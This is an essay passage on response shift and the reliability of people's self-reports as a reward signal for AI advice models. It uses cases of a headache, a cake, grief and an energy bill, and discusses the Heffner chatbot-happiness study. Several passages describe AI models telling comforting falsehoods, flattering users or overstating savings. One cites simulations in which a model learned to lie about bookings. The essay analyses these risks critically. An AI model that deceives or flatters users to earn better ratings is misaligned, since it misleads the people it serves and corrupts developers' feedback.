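A report can also mislead because the person's way of judging has changed since her last one. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, used the term "response shift" for such changes in people adapting to a serious illness. The idea helped to explain why some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, illustrate the three changes that Sprangers and Schwartz described:

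- *Recalibration* changes the person's internal scale. A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then a kidney stone gives him a new idea of the worst pain, and he rates the same back pain 3.
- *Reprioritization* changes how much each part of the thing matters. After a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, good relationships may matter more to her quality of life than physical ability.
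- *Reconceptualization* changes what she thinks the thing includes. After a period of depression, she may count exhaustion as part of her mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

Recalibration makes ratings from different times hard to compare. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. When he saw the two numbers side by side, he decided the 8 should have been a 6. On his revised scale, the treatment had reduced his pain by one point instead of three.

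His revision could be wrong too. Researchers have used such revisions since the 1970s, when Howard and colleagues studied a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants called it beneficial in interviews but rated themselves more dogmatic than before, perhaps because they had become stricter judges of themselves. The researchers proposed asking people at the end to rate their starting point again. But this works only if people remember their starting point well, and Conway and Ross's students remembered theirs poorly.

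Response shifts are common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, found that 130 of 150 studies had detected at least one. But the studies tested more than 30 effects each on average, and only 16% of those effects showed a shift. Most of the median sizes for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If patients' pain ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of that size is about half a point on a ten-point scale.

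An adviser's words can cause such shifts, though no adviser was trying to cause these. Vanier and colleagues mention a patient who stops comparing her pain with the worst she has ever had and starts comparing it with "what my doctor told me to expect". A chatbot could give a user the same kind of standard in one sentence.

Not every shift is an error. The man with back pain gives a different number for the same pain, so his ratings are harder to compare. But if the woman in the car crash now cares most about her friends, and has good friends, her life may really be going better by her own values. Vanier and colleagues describe both views of response shift, as a fault in the measurement and as a psychological change in the thing being measured.

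### A headache, a cake, a loss and a bill

The same difficulty arises when an answer changes what a person feels. Whether her report is still a good guide to the result depends on what she wanted.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a headache. The model recommends a glass of water and half an hour in a dark room, and confidently promises that the pain will be gone by evening. Because she believes the promise, her head hurts less. She wanted to feel less pain, so the promise has improved the result, and her lower pain rating is accurate. But she might instead give a lower rating because she is reluctant to contradict such a confident adviser, even though her head hurts as much as it would have without the promise.

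A headache can also be a symptom of another problem. If hers comes from a boiler leaking carbon monoxide, she is still in danger even if the pain goes away. The asthma patients who felt better after a placebo had a similar problem.

A cake may taste better to someone because the model told her it's the best lemon cake she will ever make. If she baked it for herself, enjoyment was the goal, and the praise gave her more of it. If she baked it for guests who never saw the praise, her enjoyment is only evidence of how the cake will taste to them, and that evidence is too favorable. Even when she eats the cake alone, the developer can't tell from her rating how much of her pleasure came from the recipe. Training on her rating could lead the model to suggest a mediocre recipe more often, and the next user may not believe the praise.

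With grief, the way a person sees her loss is part of the result. Imagine a woman who was abroad when her father died and can't forgive herself. The model suggests that she also think about how she phoned him every Sunday for twenty years. If this helps, the advice has changed how she sees her loss, which is what she asked for. It would distort her report only if it changed how she rated the same grief, for instance by telling her that most mourners feel far worse. She may also want more than relief. Many people wouldn't want to grieve less by caring less about the person who died, but that would look like success on a rating of distress.

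Ana's contentment is different because she asked how to cut her bill. After following answer B, she's pleased because she believes she has saved £100. Only she can report that she's pleased, and she reports it truthfully. But she wanted to save money, so her contentment matters mainly as evidence that she did, and the meter shows that she saved only £20.

### Three ways to decide whether a report counts

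As a rule for such cases, a developer could ask whether the person would stand by her report if she knew how the model's answer had influenced it. Ana wouldn't, once she learned that the model had overstated what she would have paid. The mourner probably would, because she can see what the model suggested and still find it a fair way to think about her father. The cake eater might laugh at the praise and still say she enjoyed the cake.

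The main difficulty with this rule is that explaining the influence to someone can end the experience she reported. If someone tells the user with the headache that a promise relieved it, her pain may come back. Her earlier relief would still have been real, so the developer should ask whether she stands by her account of that afternoon, not how her head feels now. A person may also stand by a report because the answer has thoroughly changed her. In Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude, most of the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept them even after suffering harm. The wording of the explanation can also influence her again.

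Another rule is to count a report only if it lasts. This is a useful test when the person wanted something lasting, such as a way to live with a loss, but it is weak evidence that her report is accurate. The rule would filter out politeness at the end of a conversation, or a good mood that has gone by morning. It would also exclude brief benefits that are worth having, such as a painless afternoon before a headache returns the next day. And some misleading reports last for years. Ana may stay content indefinitely, and a patient whose scale has changed may go on using the new one.

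The developer could instead discount any report that rests on a false belief. This rule gives the right answer for Ana, but taken literally it excludes too many reports. If the user's headache eased because she wrongly thought the model had medical training, her report that it eased is still true. The mourner may find comfort in a religious belief that the developer doesn't share, and the developer seems to have no right to mark her relief as an error.

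A narrower version works better: a false belief should count against a report only when it concerns the success being reported. Ana is content because she falsely believes she saved £100. The user with the headache was wrong about the model's medical training, and that belief helped cause her relief, but she is pleased that her head stopped hurting, which it did. The developer may still want to penalize the model for lying about its training, but the lie doesn't show that her pain rating is wrong.

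### Whether false contentment is good for someone

Even if Ana's contentment is poor evidence of a saving, it might still be good for her. Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick argued that we wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he's right, Ana's pleasure doesn't give her what she wanted, however long it lasts.

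Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), argues that happiness alone makes a life go well. He accepts that people want real friends and real achievements, but thinks they come to want these things because pursuing them usually makes people happy. On his view, their refusal to plug into an experience machine shows what they desire, which may differ from what would benefit them. The refusal may also come partly from attachment to the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, many chose to stay, and their choices depended on what their life outside would be like.

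For Ana, the disagreement matters less than one might expect. Answer A would have saved her £120, and she would have been reasonably content with that too. Someone who cares only about how her life feels can still prefer A, because the extra £100 could pay for a warmer bedroom or a weekend away. Ana's false belief also means she'll probably rely on the same poor advice next winter.

The disagreement between Silverstein and Nozick matters more when nothing else depends on the truth. Suppose the mourner asks whether her father suffered, and the model assures her that he didn't, though the medical notes she has shared suggest that he did. She never finds out, and she sleeps better. On Silverstein's view, the comfort benefits her and has no obvious downside. Someone persuaded by Nozick can reply that she wanted to know what had happened to her father and now only feels as if she knows.

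More reports can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect her to report feeling better. But a developer chooses what to reward across many conversations. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model trained only on giving advice also learned to lie about bookings. Rewarding kind falsehoods could similarly teach a model to tell them to people who need the truth. That risk gives even someone who accepts Silverstein's view a reason to oppose the reward.

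### Happiness after talking to a chatbot

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using people's own experience as a target for training. In the study, 334 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 about topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression, and another 193 wrote short journal entries on the same topics. After each conversation or entry, participants answered the question "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

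On nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after talking with the chatbot than after journaling, and the difference was larger for negative topics. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases. When people discussed negative topics, their messages gradually became more positive.

The question suits its purpose because a person needn't compare her mood with what it would have been otherwise, or decide whether the chatbot improved it. The journaling group provides that comparison, though imperfectly. Heffner and colleagues don't describe assigning people to the two groups at random, and the chatbot users were older on average (45 against 37) and included a smaller share of women. The difference in mood remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. People's first messages to the chatbot also closely resembled the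 journal entries in length and tone, which suggests that the groups started out alike.

Timing may explain part of the result. People in the journaling group rated their happiness after writing for about a minute on a topic such as the time they felt most depressed. The chatbot group talked for about five minutes before giving their ratings, so they had longer to move on from the memory. A conversation with a person, or five minutes of writing, would have been a closer comparison.

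Heffner and colleagues call well-being a crucial metric for AI safety, because developers could train models to improve it directly instead of relying on proxies. For a person who mainly wants to feel better that evening, momentary happiness is close to the goal. But if she feels guilty because she has hurt a friend, the guilt is also evidence that she has something to put right. A chatbot that cheers her up could earn a high rating and leave the friendship damaged. Heffner and colleagues also warn that positive conversations might distract people from deeper therapeutic work. They leave open whether the effect on happiness lasts.

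### Rewarding an experience

When the goal of advice is to change how a person feels, a developer should base the model's reward on that person's report. If a user wants less pain, for example, the number of painkillers she takes is a less direct measure than her own pain rating, and rewarding a lower number could teach a model to discourage people from taking tablets they need.

The report can still be too favorable, and the error is harder to find than in Ana's case. A developer can compare homes that saved the same amount. But nobody can select users who felt the same amount of pain to see whether a confident promise changed their ratings, because those ratings are the main evidence of their pain. If users who read the promise report one point less pain, they may be in less pain, using the scale differently, or trying to be agreeable.

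Other evidence can help show whether a person's pain eased or she changed how she rates it. Some response shift studies ask patients to rate the same imaginary state of health at different times. A developer could ask users to rate a described headache, such as one that makes it hard to read but not to talk, before and after they get advice. If the promise also lowered their ratings of the described headache, the promise probably changed how they use the scale. Behavior is also useful evidence, since a person in less pain should find it easier to work or sleep. But she may also push herself to work because the model promised that she could.

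Asking people about several states can help show whether their answers are merely polite. In Cachia and colleagues' six-week trial of a well-being app, users reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress. If users had just wanted to please, all these answers should have improved. This is only weak evidence against politeness, because the students weren't a clinical group and many may have had little depression to report.

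The wording and timing of a question can also affect the answer. The FDA's 2009 guidance favors questions about a patient's current or recent state, because how she feels when she answers can affect her memory of an earlier state. It recommends that she answer before other tests at a clinic visit, so that the tests don't influence her answers. If patients might have guessed their treatment, it suggests not showing them their earlier ratings. Hiding earlier ratings would keep a user from adjusting today's number to show an improvement, but it would also have kept the radiation patient from noticing that his 8 should have been a 6. A developer could collect the new rating before showing the user the old one, and keep both the original answer and any correction.
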